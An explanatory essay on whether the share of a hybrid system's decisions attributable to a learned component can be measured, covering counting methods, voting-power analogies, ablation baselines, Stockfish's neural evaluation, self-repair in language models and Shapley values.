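# Can the share of a system's decisions due to a learned component be measured?

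## What does it mean to say that a system is mostly rule-based?

Many organisations make decisions with hybrid systems, which combine machine learning with rules that people wrote. In machine learning, a program adjusts a set of numbers until its outputs fit past data. The resulting model might score loan applicants, rank job candidates or summarise a case file. A rule is an instruction such as "refuse anyone under 18". The owner of a hybrid system will often say that "most of the logic is rule-based" or "the AI only assists", and a listener will probably conclude, perhaps correctly, that the learned part has little effect on who gets the loan or the job. But these descriptions can mean several things, some easy to check and some very hard, so they can be true in one sense and false in another.

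*SMACE* (Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues, 2021) describes how such systems usually look in business. One or more models make predictions about a customer, and a list of rules turns those predictions, together with facts such as the customer's age, into an outcome. In the paper's example, a phone company tries to keep customers by offering a 10% discount to those who are 45 or younger and have a predicted risk of leaving ("churn") of 0.5 or higher. Companies keep rules around their models partly because policies change quickly. After a bad quarter, a firm may want to take fewer risks, and editing one rule is much less work than retraining a model. Some requirements are also strict, such as a car rental firm's minimum age, and training a model on examples doesn't easily guarantee that its outputs will meet them.

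Hiring software can have a similar design. Workday, a supplier of personnel software, offers employers a tool called Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can also screen applicants by their own criteria, without AI. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes both methods, in a lawsuit by applicants over 40 who allege that Workday's AI recommendations put older people at a disadvantage. The court had to separate the two methods to decide who could join the suit. It excluded applicants whom the software had sorted only by criteria the employer selected, because Workday would then be "no different from an excel spreadsheet" in the employer's hands. Workday may still argue later that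 its AI merely implements employers' preferences by rote. The order does not find that the tool discriminates. Workday's *Trust by Design* calls the claims false, and *Workday's AI lawsuit keeps spotlight on AI-powered recruiting* (DeRose, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the case was ongoing.

Workday also makes an "only assists" statement in its post *Demystifying AI in Hiring*, where it writes that "Workday AI does not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. The quoted sentence is about who takes the final step. It would remain true even if an employer took every final step personally but never interviewed anyone with a "low" label.

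The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, denies that its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool has a learned component. The tool's "business rules" include or exclude cases on set conditions and return the results in order of priority, and a member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator for freedom of information, that the tool "is not trained" and "provides recommendations only" (*Decision notice*, 2024). It says the tool recommends only which case a caseworker should take up next, not whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. Privacy International, a campaign group, counters in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* that these recommendations inform decisions on detention and removal.

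If the Home Office is right on every point, IPIC has no learned component, but the influence of the tool as a whole remains an open question. "Rule-based" describes how a tool was built, and "recommendations only" describes where it sits in a process. A tool can have a large or small effect however it was built and almost wherever it sits.

### Influence and share

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. A *hand-written rule* is an instruction whose condition and result a person chose. A component's *influence* is how much the system's decisions would change if the component behaved differently. Its *share* is that influence as a fraction of the influence of all the components.

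Influence in this sense always involves a comparison with decisions that the system did not make, and even a complete list of its parts does not provide that comparison. Calculating each part's share also requires that the parts' influences add up to a total, and they may not.

### Three readings of "most"

A person who calls a system mostly rule-based may be describing what people built. An engineer can quickly count the rules, models and lines of code and report the proportions, but these depend on the unit. A system can be nearly all rules by lines of code and nearly all model by parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because the main program may need only three lines to call a model with millions of parameters.

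The person may instead mean most of what *runs*, counted either by the steps the software carries out or by the cases each part handles. Suppose the phone company reviews 10,000 customers under its rule, and 7,000 of them are over 45. The age condition alone decides those 7,000 cases, so the company can truthfully report that a plain rule decides 70% of cases. The other 3,000 customers already meet the age condition, so the churn score alone decides which of them get the discount. "Mostly rule-based" then describes the caseload correctly, but it would be quite misleading to tell a customer of 30 that. If the company instead scores every customer overnight, whether or not it will need the score, the model runs in 100% of cases.

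A count of what a system processes can also include far more than the learned component's decisions. Workday told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected using Workday" during the period the lawsuit covers. That figure counts rejections made through Workday's platform, where employers can leave the AI features off. The court called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join the suit.

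Finally, "most" may refer to most of the *influence* on outcomes. Applicants and regulators generally want to know about this influence, and people tend to assume an owner is describing it when the owner is reporting one of the counts. Laws on automated decisions have their own tests of influence, which may not match any of these readings.

The number of rules gives a firm a reasonable guide to how much of its policy a manager can change without retraining anything, but it is poor evidence about outcomes.

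### One job, 100 applicants

An invented case, simple enough to calculate exactly, shows how much the counts can differ. A company has one job and 100 applicants. A learned module scores all 100 and shortlists the top five. Forty hand-written rules then add or subtract points, for example two points for a particular certificate, and the system picks the applicant with the highest total. There are no ties, and no person intervenes.

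The example also assumes that the rules' ranking is independent of the shortlisting. If the company ran its 40 rules on all 100 applicants, a person's place in that ranking would give no information about whether the module shortlists that person. Real pipelines will often break this assumption, because people usually design both stages to find good candidates and to use much the same documents. The assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but any result that depends on it applies only where the assumption holds.

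The company can accurately say that 40 of the system's 41 parts are hand-written rules. By that count, the learned module is 2.4% of the system. Suppose also that the module has a million trained parameters and that each rule has two numbers, a threshold and a points value. Other ways of counting the same system then give the figures below.

| What one counts | Learned module | Hand-written rules | Learned part of the count |
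|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 1 | 40 | 2.4% |
| Evaluations (one part applied to one applicant) | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Stages of the process | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Applicants turned away | 95 | 4 | 96% |
| Numbers stored in the parts | 1,000,000 | 80 | 99.99% |

Every percentage in the last column is correct, so an owner who wants the module to look small can count parts, and a vendor who wants to sell the same system as advanced AI can count parameters.

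The 96% is also a count, though it looks more like a measure of influence than the other figures do because a rejection affects the applicant. With one job and 100 applicants, 99 people would be rejected whatever the module did, and of the 95 it removed, at most one would have got the job if the rules had ranked everybody. The number of rejections is therefore a poor measure of how often the module changes who is hired. Measuring that requires comparing two versions of the system.

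### Votes and voting power

Students of voting have long had the same problem, in a form one can check by hand. A member's votes can be counted, but the member's power depends on how often they are *pivotal*, meaning that changing their vote alone would change the outcome. A component is pivotal in the same sense when changing its output alone would change the decision.

The standard example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, for a total of 17. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the other countries in favour held exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other member had an even number, as *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (2015) points out. Luxembourg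 therefore had 5.9% of the votes but no power. Belgium, with one more vote, was pivotal in 6 of the 32 ways in which the other five countries could vote. Brams and Affuso probably gave the first academic demonstration of Luxembourg's position, in 1976, according to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025).

That textbook story is only partly right. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) finds that, under the treaty, the plain 12-vote rule applied when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Other weighted votes needed 12 votes *and* the approval of at least four of the six countries. Germany, France and Italy together had 12 votes but were only three countries, so Luxembourg could make a motion pass by joining them. It was pivotal in one of the 32 combinations. Luxembourg had one vote under both procedures, and only the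 rule for combining the votes differed.

The paper then supposes that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which cooperated closely, first settled a common position by majority and then cast their five votes together. The bloc is pivotal when exactly two of the three large countries are in favour, because their 8 votes fall short of the required 12 and the bloc's 5 bring the total to 13. If each large country is as likely to vote yes as no, that happens in 3 of 8 cases. Inside the bloc, Luxembourg is pivotal when Belgium and the Netherlands disagree, which is half the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives Luxembourg a power of 3/16, or 0.1875, the same as Belgium and the Netherlands, although it has no power in a single round of voting.

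Weights of 50, 49 and 1 with a quota of 51 give an even starker result. A motion passes only when the member with 50 and at least one other member vote for it, since 49 and 1 make only 50. The member with 49 is therefore pivotal only when the 50 is in favour and the 1 is against, and the member with 1 is pivotal only when the 50 is in favour and the 49 is against, so they have equal power. The member with 50 is pivotal in three of the four ways the others can vote, which gives it three times the power of the member with 49 for one extra vote. *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (2008) makes the general point that players with very different weights can have exactly the same effect on a result, which is why researchers measure power with indices based on pivotal cases rather than by weights alone.

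Like Luxembourg, a rule in a hybrid system can be counted without ever being pivotal. If a company has one rule that refuses everyone under 21 and another that refuses everyone under 18, the second is never pivotal, because the first already refuses the same people. It still adds one to the count of hand-written rules. A system that has grown over ten years may contain dozens of these redundant rules, and each makes the learned part look smaller in a count of components.

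Adding parts to a system can even raise the influence of a part that makes up a shrinking share of the total. Luxembourg gained voting power with each of the early enlargements of the EEC, a result that *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* credits to a second study by Brams and Affuso, from 1985. Similarly, a lender's hybrid system might have 40 rules that settle every case and a model whose score the software records but never uses. The model is 1 part in 41 and has no influence. If someone adds a forty-first rule, "refuse if the score is below 0.3", the model becomes 1 part in 42, but its score can now cause a loan to be refused.

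The comparison with voting is limited because Council members vote on the same proposal under a fixed quota, whereas the module in the hiring example acts first and the rules then work with whatever it passes on. Any power index for the Council would need more work before it could be applied to the hiring system. In both cases, however, influence depends on how the parts combine, so a number attached to one part, such as the percentage weight that a scoring formula gives to a model's score, cannot by itself show how much influence that part has.

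### Where the learned part ends

All of these counts assume that someone can sort the parts into learned and hand-written. That is often easy, but some parts are hard to classify, including the phone company's discount rule. A manager may well have chosen the age of 45 and the 10% discount, but the threshold of 0.5 could have been chosen by hand or learned from data. If the manager picked it because it seemed sensible, it is part of a hand-written rule. If an analyst tried every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 on last year's customers and kept the most profitable one, it is a learned component with a single parameter by the definition above, even though a person typed it in. The rule also uses a model's output, so the group of customers it covers can shift whenever the company retrains the model, even if no one edits the rule.

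A learning algorithm can produce a whole list of rules. The ICO's *Annexe 2*, a guide to algorithmic techniques, includes "rule/decision lists and sets", which are series of if-then statements that turn facts about a case into a prediction. In a decision list, the statements are ordered, and each applies only where the earlier ones did not. In a decision set, the statements are unordered and vote with different weights, so Luxembourg's problem applies directly. The ICO rates these techniques among the easiest to interpret. Forty such statements could look exactly like the 40 rules in the hiring example, and a reader who had only the text could not tell that an algorithm had fitted them to past hiring decisions. The term "rule-based" tends to conflate whether people can read a rule with whether a person chose it.

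Rules written by a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text, are also hard to classify. Suppose a personnel manager asks such a model for 40 screening rules and pastes them into the system. No learned component runs when the system later picks an applicant, but the conditions and points came from a trained model. If the manager went through the draft, considered alternatives and changed some of the rules, it seems fair to say that a person chose them. That seems much less fair if the manager accepted all 40 in a minute, and there is no obvious point between these cases where the answer changes. The definitions do not resolve this, but an inventory could list such rules separately, along with who reviewed them.

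People also shape the parts that everyone agrees are learned. They pick the training data and decide what the model should predict, and an employer whose past choices make up the data has in a sense written part of the model. If all such influence counted, every component would be human-made and the distinction would be useless. Whether a component counts as learned therefore depends only on whether training or a person's direct choice set its behaviour.

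These labels have a large effect on the counts. If it turned out that data had set the thresholds in 10 of the hiring example's 40 rules, the learned share of the system would rise from 1 part in 41 (2.4%) to 11 in 41 (27%), though no applicant's result would change. The shortlisting module's influence would also stay the same, because it does not depend on how the other parts are labeled. This is a reason to measure each component's influence first and label the components afterwards. A total for "the learned part" would still be uncertain if it were unclear which components count as learned.

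### Claims that run the other way

"Mostly rules" and "only assists" make the learned part sound small. Companies that are raising money have an incentive to make it sound large, and two American cases show how much they can overstate its share.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retail site with a single tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York announced securities fraud and wire fraud charges against its founder, Albert Saniger. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Saniger told investors that AI made the purchases without human intervention, apart from some "edge cases", and raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a call centre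 in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. These are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent.

The law firm White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* adds that, according to the indictment, investors relied on a claimed success rate of 93% to 97%. A success rate differs from an automation rate because a purchase completed by a clerk also counts as a success. Even an automation rate would not have isolated the AI. Prosecutors allege that in 2021 Saniger had engineers build "bots" for some transactions after telling people that Nate did not use any. If the bots had handled every purchase, the app would have had an automation rate of 100%, but investors would not have learned from it what the AI could do.

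Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. It reported that restaurants using the system had "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, found in its *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) that the rate counted only interventions by restaurant employees. Workers elsewhere, mostly in the Philippines and India, entered every order in the first version of Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022. They still entered about 70% of orders in a more advanced version, which the company began testing in June 2023. Some of the published rates also came from another supplier's technology, which Presto had not made clear. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

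One Presto executive had complained internally in January 2023 that "AI is doing NONE of the work". For entering orders with the company's first version, that matches what the SEC found. The software still turned the customer's speech into text, which a worker read on a screen to enter the order. Speech recognition therefore ran on every order, while the number of orders that no human touched was zero. Neither figure measures how much the software influenced the orders. If the software transcribed "ten" as "two", the customer could get the wrong meal even though a person had entered the order. How often that happened would depend on how often workers noticed and corrected errors in the text.

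## What changes when the learned part is removed or replaced?

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces one component of a system, reruns the system and records what changes. Engineers mostly use ablations to find out which parts of a program improve it, but they can also be used to measure how much a learned component influences decisions.

The experimenter starts with a fixed set of cases, such as last year's applications, and records what the system decided in each. The choice of cases affects the result. In the phone company's discount scheme, the churn score can change the offer to a 30-year-old customer but never to a 60-year-old, so an experiment that sampled only pensioners would measure the model's influence as zero.

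The experimenter must also choose which outcome to record. A count of changed decisions comes closest to influence as defined above. Accuracy can stay the same while many decisions change. For example, a replacement might correct 50 wrongful refusals but refuse 50 people whom the original system rightly approved, changing 100 decisions. Someone worried about harm might record only the wrongful refusals, or the difference in hiring rates between older and younger applicants.

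The experimenter then replaces the component with a substitute, reruns every later stage and compares the two sets of decisions case by case. If the system involves chance, as language models often do, it helps to also run the unchanged system twice. If 10% of decisions differ between two runs of the unchanged system, a 12% difference after the replacement is weak evidence that the component matters.

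### Choosing a baseline

Most components have to be replaced rather than just removed, because later stages need an input. Without a shortlist, the 40 hiring rules would have no candidates to choose from, and the company would hire no one. Every decision would change, but deleting almost any stage of almost any process would have the same effect. The substitute is called the *baseline*, and the choice of baseline determines what the experiment measures.

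| Baseline | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random output | Draw five applicants by lot | How much do decisions depend on the component's output being better than chance, or at least different from it? |
| Constant | Give every customer a churn score of 0 | What would the other parts decide if the component treated everyone alike? |
| Average | Give every customer the model's average score | What does the component add by telling customers apart? |
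| Older version | Bring back last year's filter | What did the latest change do? |
| Perfect oracle | Supply the true answer, where someone knows it | How much could a better component improve the result? |
| Person | Ask a recruiter to pick five applicants | What would the organisation decide without the software? |

A model's measured influence can depend on which constant replaces its scores, even if the constant seems neutral. Suppose the phone company's model gives 900 of the 3,000 younger customers a churn score of 0.5 or higher. Setting every score to 0 takes the discount away from those 900, while setting every score to 1 gives it to the other 2,100. Across all 10,000 customers, the model's measured influence is 9% in the first experiment and 21% in the second.

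Replacing a learned component with an oracle, which always gives the right answer, measures how much a better component could improve the system, not how much the current one influences its decisions. If the component is already right every time, the replacement changes nothing, even if every decision depends on that component.

When an owner says the AI has little effect on who gets hired, the most relevant baseline is probably whatever the company would otherwise use, such as a recruiter or an older filter. A regulator who wants to know how much the outcome depends on the module may prefer a random baseline. Both baselines are reasonable, but they can give very different numbers.

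### The hiring example with each part replaced

Suppose the company in the hiring example fills many vacancies, each with 100 new applicants. If a lottery replaces the learned module and draws five names, the person originally hired makes the new shortlist 5% of the time. Even then, someone else on the new list may have more points. Overall, the job goes to a different person in about 97% of cases.

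Replacing the module with an older hand-written filter gives a much lower figure. Suppose the filter picks four of the same five people as the module. The two shortlists then contain six different people, four of whom are on both. The hire stays the same only if the rules rank one of those four highest of the six. The example assumes that the rules' ranking is independent of both the module's choices and the filter's, so each of the six is equally likely to rank highest. The hire therefore changes in two cases out of six, or one third.

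Two shortlists that share *k* names contain 10 − *k* distinct people between them, and the chance that both lead to the same hire is *k*/(10 − *k*). With three names in common, the hire changes in 57% of cases, and with two it changes in 75%. A random shortlist shares no names with the original about 77% of the time and one name about 21% of the time, which is why the hire changes in 97% of cases on average. A company could truthfully report that its new module selects 80% of the same names as the old filter, and a third of its jobs would still go to someone else.

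The company could also drop the shortlist and let the rules rank all 100 applicants. This would change the hire in 95% of cases, because the applicant with the most points overall has a 5% chance of being on the module's shortlist. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the module always shortlisted the five applicants the rules rank highest, dropping the shortlist would change nothing, but replacing it with a random one would still change the hire in 95% of cases.

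The company can also replace the rules. If it keeps the real shortlist but picks one of the five candidates at random instead of applying the rules, it hires a different person in 80% of cases.

Saying that the module "changes 97% of hires" is therefore meaningless without naming the baseline, since other baselines give equally correct figures of 95% and 33% for the same module. The separate effects also need not add up to 100%. Here, replacing the module changes 97% of hires and replacing the rules changes 80%, for a total of 177%. Replacing both at once amounts to hiring a random applicant and changes 99% of hires. The sum is larger because in most cases either replacement alone changes the hire, so both experiments count those cases.

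Rescaling the two numbers to add up to 100% hides the problem. The module's share would be 55% (97/177) with the random shortlist as the baseline, but 29% (33/113) with the older filter. Dividing the overlap between the parts requires another rule, such as the Shapley value from game theory.

### A neural network inside a hand-written search

Stockfish, a free chess program stronger than any human player, is an unusually well-measured real case. It searches through possible sequences of moves and assigns a value to the positions it reaches. Until August 2020, it calculated that value with a formula built from chess concepts chosen by experts, of the kind used to judge whether a king is safe. The developers tuned the formula with test games, so some of its numbers may count as learned, but people designed its structure. They then added a neural network, called NNUE, that could calculate the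 value instead, within the same search.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games between the two versions. The version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring about 63% of the available points. That is a lead of 93 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength. In another 40,000 games, with more time and computing power, its lead was 89 points. Because both sides used the same search, the difference comes from the evaluation and from the time it takes to compute.

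The baseline is an older version of Stockfish that already had a good evaluation, so the 93 points measure what the network added to it. They do not measure how much of Stockfish's strength comes from evaluating positions. A version with random values would probably play terribly, which would make the evaluation look far more important. The search would look just as important if the developers replaced it with random moves.

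Comparisons between whole releases are harder to interpret because the gain may not come from the learned part alone. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported a 130-point gain over version 11, but that gain also reflects changes other than the network. The release note for Stockfish 18 gives a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, but that release had both a new network design and a heavily refined search.

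At first, replacing the network with the formula in some positions made the program stronger. The network was slower than the formula, so using it left less time for searching. On the day the network was added, the Stockfish contributor MJZ1977 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, proposed using it only when the two sides had fairly equal material and using the formula for all other positions. In a test of 3,168 games, the mixed version won 560 and lost 400.

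By 2023 Stockfish's classical evaluation formula made up roughly 25% of the program's code but handled only positions that were nearly decided. The developers removed it, which weakened the program by about 2 Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each, according to Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, which reproduces the developers' note on the change. Yet *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, rates the same formula about 250 points weaker than the neural network.

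These numbers are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The 250 points are the difference between a program that uses the formula everywhere and one that uses the network everywhere. The program lost the 2 points when the network also took over the few positions that the formula still handled. The formula, a quarter of the code, therefore added almost no playing strength by then, although a program without the network would still have depended on it. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the formula, also added a second neural network to evaluate easily decided positions quickly.

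Stockfish's developers have tested the hand-written rules of the search in the same way, by switching off one at a time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121* (2018) lists the razoring rule as worth 2 Elo points and the singular extensions rule as worth 60. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, repeated the tests with 20,000 games per rule and found that futility pruning, which abandons lines of play that look unlikely to matter, had gone from about 30 points to about 50 in a year and a half. Only the margins in its code had changed, and VandeVondele attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search. A component's influence can therefore change considerably even if nobody rewrites it, so a measurement from an earlier version of a system may be out of date.

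### Repairing one part at a time

For some tasks, people can stand in for a near-perfect component. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues did this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) with a program that captioned photographs. All three of its parts were learned. A visual detector listed words for the picture's contents, a language model turned those words into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chose the best one.

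The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of one part at a time on 1,000 images. The program then ran its later stages on the corrected output, and other workers rated the final captions to determine how many were satisfactory.

| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
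| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The program's designers wrongly expected repairs to the detector to help more than repairs to the reranker. The sum of effects measured separately can be smaller or larger than the joint effect. In this program, the separate gains add up to 27.5 points, slightly less than the gain from repairing everything, while in the hiring example the separate effects add up to far more than the joint effect.

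The low figure for the language model, 1.5 points, measures the value of one particular repair, in which workers could delete captions that were clumsy or made no sense but could not write better ones. A language model that produced better captions might have helped much more, and Nushi and colleagues concluded that the language model was limiting the benefit of repairs to the detector.

Some repairs made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Correct input can cause errors in a later component that has only ever received input containing the earlier component's usual mistakes.

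The same problem affects removal experiments. Suppose the hiring module has always screened out people without a required licence, so nobody wrote a rule about licences. If a random shortlist replaces the module's, the 40 rules might pick somebody who cannot legally do the job. The experiment would correctly attribute that hire to the module's absence, but a company actually operating without the module would quickly add the missing rule. One remedy is to draw the random names only from applicants who hold the licence. This keeps the random shortlist closer to the inputs the rules normally get, but it also leaves part of the module's screening in place.

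### When a replacement changes nothing

A result of zero does not prove that a component has no influence, because a later component may be ignoring its output. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) gives an example from a simulated stock market that switches between rising, stagnant and crisis periods. In the trading program, a detector infers the current type of period from past returns, a generator produces possible future returns to match, and an allocator chooses a portfolio. The outcome is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns fluctuate.

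Because the market was simulated, Alzahrani knew the true type of each period and gave it to the generator in place of the detector's estimate. Over 16 paired runs, this perfect information changed the Sharpe ratio by 0.041, with a margin of error of 0.153 either way. The detector was poor, and in markets with more extreme returns it recognised only 7% of crisis periods, so the lack of a clear change in the Sharpe ratio does not show that the detector was already good enough.

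The generator lost most of the information. Even when given the true type of period, it reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. A much simpler method, which drew past returns from periods of the same type, reproduced 101%. When Alzahrani bypassed the generator and gave the allocator clean historical data for the right type of period, the Sharpe ratio rose by 0.68.

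Alzahrani therefore counts the bypass as evidence that the generator is a bottleneck but records the result for the detector as "unresolved". This seems right, because a replacement that improves the outcome shows that something was missing at that point, while a replacement with no visible effect might mean that the component is unimportant or that a later part is masking the effect. Alzahrani did not run the experiment needed to test the detector properly, which would replace it once with the existing generator in place and once with a better generator.

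A null result can still be useful for understanding the current system. If the generator doesn't use the detector's output, the detector has little influence on today's portfolios. But the owner can't use that result to promise that the detector will stay unimportant, because repairing the generator might suddenly make the detector's errors matter.

Having few choices in the later stages can hide the value of better information in the same way. Alzahrani also calculated what perfect knowledge of the market was worth to an ideal trader. A trader who could only switch between two fixed portfolios gained 0.07 ± 0.08 over the best fixed mixture of the two. One who could use a separate portfolio for each type of period gained 0.28 ± 0.08. A phone company that can only offer a 10% discount or nothing would similarly gain little from a more precise churn score, except for customers near the threshold.

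Repairs may also work only in combination. The generator passes its results to the allocator in several forms, including the average returns and the full set of scenarios. Repairing the averages alone gained 0.020 and repairing the scenarios alone gained 0.079, but repairing both gained 0.221. Six runs were too few, however, to establish that the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains.

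### Parts that compensate for a loss

Ablation can also understate a component's role when another part does the same job. Suppose a lender's model and one of its hand-written rules both refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy. Removing either one changes none of these refusals, because the other still makes them. Experiments that removed one at a time would find that neither had any influence, and only removing both would show their effect.

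The backup in that example was already at work, but researchers have found parts of language models whose contribution changes *after* a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters. Such a model is a stack of layers that each add to a running total, and the final total determines the score of every possible next word. Researchers can calculate how much a layer adds directly to the leading word's score. They can also replace the layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts and see how far the score falls.

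Across 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain player played, replacing a layer usually lowered the leading word's score by less than the layer had directly contributed, although disruption to later layers could have made the drop larger. When the researchers replaced one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and certain late layers that normally lowered the leading word's score lowered it less. In the middle of the model, where the effect was strongest, these responses together made up for about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues warned against concluding that a component is unimportant because removing or replacing it has little effect.

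In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) later removed much smaller parts, single attention heads, from several families of models running on ordinary text and found that this "self-repair" was common. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of the repair came from simple arithmetic. Before calculating the final scores, these models divide the running total by a measure of its size. Removing one contribution usually makes the total smaller, so the division makes the remaining contributions count for more. A credit formula that averages the available scores would behave similarly if one score were missing.

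Rushing and Nanda also found that this effect depended on what replaced the head's output. They studied one head in a small model, looking at the words where it contributed most. The division strengthened the remaining contributions for 91% of those words when the substitute was the head's output on other text, 99% when it was the head's average output and 100% when it was zero. In this model, substituting zero disturbed the rest of the calculation more than substituting an ordinary output did.

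Some of this compensation may be part of how the models normally work. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, though not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even when nobody has removed anything. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Removing a layer would then also leave the next layer with less to reverse, and some of the apparent repair could just be the next layer no longer making that correction. A layer's direct contribution would also exaggerate its effect on the answer, because the next layer normally cancels some of it.

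People, unlike fixed rules, can compensate when the learned module is replaced. A recruiter who gets five obviously unsuitable names from a random shortlist may well open the full list of applicants and search it by hand. The experiment would then record few changed hires, and the module would look unimportant because the recruiter did extra work that nobody does when the module is running normally.

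### Tracing failures without replacing a part

Another kind of test leaves every component in place and changes the system's input. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) applies it to a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. An object detector looks for objects such as signals and speed signs and passes some of them to specialised classifiers that read the details. The test adds fog, snow or blur to an image and compares each module's output with what it produced for the original. If any module's output differs by more than a set tolerance, the run counts as a failure. Each module's score depends on how often it deviated in the failed runs, and dividing that score by the sum of all the scores is supposed to turn it into a share.

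The detector scored highest under all ten types of image damage for which the paper gives figures. In fog, it scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier scored 0.30, and the main-signal classifier scored 0.10. These scores add up to 0.85, but the formula should make them add up to 1, so they are safer to read as a ranking than as shares.

The method can also attribute a failure to the wrong component. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the speed-sign classifier never runs, and the algorithm counts the missing output as a deviation by the classifier. A flawless classifier could therefore get a substantial score because of the detector's mistakes. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores correlate with failures but do not establish the cause. An ablation could test the cause directly by giving the later stages the detector's output from the clear image, running everything else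 on the foggy image, and checking whether the system now reads the sign correctly.

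## Can a joint effect be divided between the parts?

In the hiring example, replacing the module with a lottery and replacing the rules with a random pick have overlapping effects. Replacing both changes 99% of hires, so the company needs a way to divide those 99 percentage points to give each part a share.

Business partners who split a joint profit have the same difficulty, and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. If the partners join the business one at a time, each adds some amount to the profit on joining. A partner's *Shapley value* is the average of that amount over every possible order of joining. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The players can also be the parts of a decision system.

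### Two parts, two orders

The calculation needs a score, written *v*(*S*), for the system when only the parts in the set *S* are in place and baselines stand in for the rest. A suitable score for the hiring example is the chance of hiring the same person as the complete system. In a system with *n* parts, the Shapley value of part *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

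The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out part *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parts in that set. The first bracket is the fraction of all *n*! orders in which the members of *S* come before part *i* and the remaining parts come after it. The second bracket is what part *i* adds to the set. With two parts there are two orders, and each has weight 1/2.

| Parts in place | Chance of the original hire, lottery as the module's baseline | Chance of the original hire, older filter as the module's baseline |
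|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Learned module only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rules only | 0.028 | 0.667 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In both columns, a random pick from the shortlist replaces the rules. The older filter shortlists the original hire 80% of the time, and a random pick then selects that person one time in five, which gives 0.16.

In the lottery case, adding the module before the rules raises the chance from 0.01 to 0.20, a gain of 0.19. Adding it after the rules raises the chance from 0.028 to 1, a gain of 0.972. The module's average gain is therefore 0.581. The rules add 0.018 if they come first and 0.80 if they come second, for an average of 0.409. The two averages sum to 0.99, which is the difference between the complete system and pure chance, so the module's share is 0.581/0.99, or about 59%.

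With the older filter as the baseline, the module adds 0.04 or 0.333, for an average of 0.187. The total to divide is now 0.84, so the module's share is about 22%. The method avoids double counting, but the result still depends on the choice of baseline as much as it did when the company replaced one part at a time.

### The four conditions

Many other formulas would also produce shares that add up. The usual argument for Shapley's is that it alone satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) sets out formally:

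- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the whole difference between the complete system and the system with every part replaced.
- **Symmetry:** two parts that would add the same amount to every set of other parts get the same value.
- **Null player:** a part that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Linearity:** when someone adds or averages two sets of scores, the values add or average in the same way. If half a company's vacancies are in sales and half in engineering, the module's value for the company is the average of its values for the two departments.

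Shapley's own list had three axioms, because his version of efficiency already covered null players, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* shows.

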